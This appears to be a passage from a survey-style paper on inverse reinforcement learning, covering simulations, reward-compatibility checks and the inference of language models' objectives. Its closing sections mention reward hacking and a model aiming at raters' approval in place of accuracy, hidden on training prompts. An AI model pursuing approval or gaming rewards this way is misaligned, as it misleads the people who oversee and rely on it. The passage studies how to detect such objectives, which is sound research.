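The paper's simulations show the same tendency to repeat the expert's actions. On a 10 by 10 grid, the expert moves right for a few steps and then stops. In the new environment, each arrow moves the agent the opposite way, so if the expert pressed the right arrow to reach a cell on the right, the agent should now press the left one. Planning with the centroid produced behaviour quite similar to that of a policy designed to match the expert's visit frequencies as closely as possible, and both tended to replay the demonstrated actions.

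Lazzati and Metelli present these simulations to illustrate how the method generalises. They do not score the result against a true reward, so the simulations don't show how often replaying is what the expert would want. Replaying seems a sensible default when actions keep their meaning, as when a driver who brakes before bends moves to another town, but a poor one when the controls have changed.

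### Explaining and predicting the agent

Predicting behaviour in the same environment doesn't require a reward, because the observed frequencies serve as the prediction. Predicting behaviour under new conditions raises the same problem as training under them. The feasible set gives a range of predictions, and the user can report the whole range or choose one prediction from it.

A reward that predicts behaviour well may still explain it badly. For example, a fondness for 75 km/h is a poor explanation of the late driver's behaviour. In the road simulation, the chosen reward values the three objects at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.02, and so ranks squares above triangles, although the agent's true reward favours triangles. The wrong ranking does not matter to a user who wants the difference between two policies, but it would mislead anyone who asked what the agent likes.

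If the recovered reward is meant to explain the expert's behaviour, we should return the feasible set, or an equivalence class if the evidence is strong enough, and assert only what all its members share. The class also has to fit the question. Potential shaping doesn't change how much the expert prefers L overall, but it can change whether the reward attributes that preference to L itself or to where L leads.

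### Checking a proposed objective

Sometimes the user already has a reward in mind and wants to know whether the expert's behaviour is consistent with it. The user then needs only a score for that reward, not a recovered one. One such score is non-compatibility, which is the return the expert loses under the proposed reward compared with the best policy. If the environment and the expert's policy are known only through a fixed dataset, PIRLO, an algorithm by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli that bounds the feasible set from inside and outside, can accept a proposed reward that lies within the inner bound and reject one that lies beyond the outer bound. It leaves any reward between the two undecided, because the data are compatible with either answer.

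In the L/R example, the proposal that the expert only wants to reach sR scores 1, and the feasible set had already excluded it. The proposal that the expert only likes playing L scores 0 and passes, but so do the widest-margin reward and the zero reward. A pass means that this objective would produce the observed behaviour here, as would many others.

Well-chosen additional environments make the check stricter. After the swap, the expert plays R. The reward that gives a positive value only to L now fails, because the expert loses 1 under it. The widest-margin reward still passes, because it values both actions equally there. It fails when both actions lead to sL, because the expert plays R again and would lose 2 under it. The zero reward passes in every environment. The score also depends on units, so dividing a bad proposal by 100 makes it look 100 times better. The user has to put proposals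 on a common scale before comparing them.

### Inferring the objectives of language models

Developers often train language models with a reward fitted to human preferences. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes the opacity of this learned reward as a problem for safety and interpretability, and suggests using IRL to examine it. In this setup, the language model is the expert and its outputs are the demonstrations.

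*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies IRL to language models to infer the implicit rewards that guide their decisions. It describes the maximum-margin principle, which, as the running example showed, can reproduce a choice but infer the wrong reasons for it. *IR$^3$* (2026) proposes a contrastive form of IRL to detect and mitigate reward hacking, in which a system collects reward in ways its designers did not intend.

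*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) deals with ambiguity most directly. Its data are pairs of outputs, one preferred by the expert, and its likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, in which an output is more likely to be preferred the further its reward exceeds the other's. The audit first estimates a probability distribution over the reward's weights, then uses uncertainty diagnostics to check whether that distribution is trustworthy, and finally tests whether the inferred reward is useful for shaping a policy. A wide distribution indicates that many rewards fit the data, so the framework uses the distribution's variance to measure non-identifiability.

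Reporting a distribution is more honest than reporting one reward, but its width depends on the prior as well as the data. Suppose u and w in our example have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unlimited data fix u + w at 0.4. The difference u − w, which decides the choice after the swap, has the same distribution as before the data, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. Doubling both priors' standard deviations would double that of u − w.

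*The Alignment Auditor* also replaces the exact distribution with a variational approximation, the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. If that family treats u and w as independent, the standard method shrinks both spreads towards zero as data accumulate, and the audit would report near certainty about two quantities that the data cannot separate.

Another difficulty is specific to systems whose choice probabilities we can read. Under entropy-regularised choice, the difference in reward between two complete answers to the same prompt is λ times the difference in their log-probabilities. So if we allow any reward, IRL only restates the model's output probabilities. It becomes informative when we restrict the reward to a few interpretable features, such as politeness or length, but the conclusion then depends on that restriction.

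The recovered reward also depends on what the model would do by default. Suppose a trained model gives a polite answer 60% of the time and a blunt one 40%. If the default is an even split, the polite answer's reward is higher by 0.41λ. We could instead take the model before this training as the default, which seems natural if the training penalised departures from it. If that earlier model was polite 20% of the time, the difference is 1.79λ. If it was polite 80% of the time, the difference is −0.98λ, so the same outputs imply a preference for bluntness.

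Language models have an advantage over animals and drivers as subjects for IRL because researchers can give them any prompt, as often as they like, and sometimes know the reward used in training. When the reward is known, researchers can test whether a method recovers it. They can also reject a claimed objective if the model's outputs score badly under it. Kim and colleagues also include language models in their experiments with imperfect demonstrators, but they fine-tune a model on what they learn and do not infer an existing model's objective.

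A recovered reward can match the training reward without showing which objective the model has. Suppose human raters reward accurate answers and can recognise accuracy on every training prompt. A model that aims at accuracy and a model that aims at the raters' approval will then give the same answers, and the recovered reward will fit both. Training a new model on that reward and checking that it behaves like the original on similar prompts would only repeat the imitation test, which rewards with quite different meanings can pass. To tell the two objectives apart, researchers need prompts on which the raters would approve of a wrong answer and the model can tell that they would.
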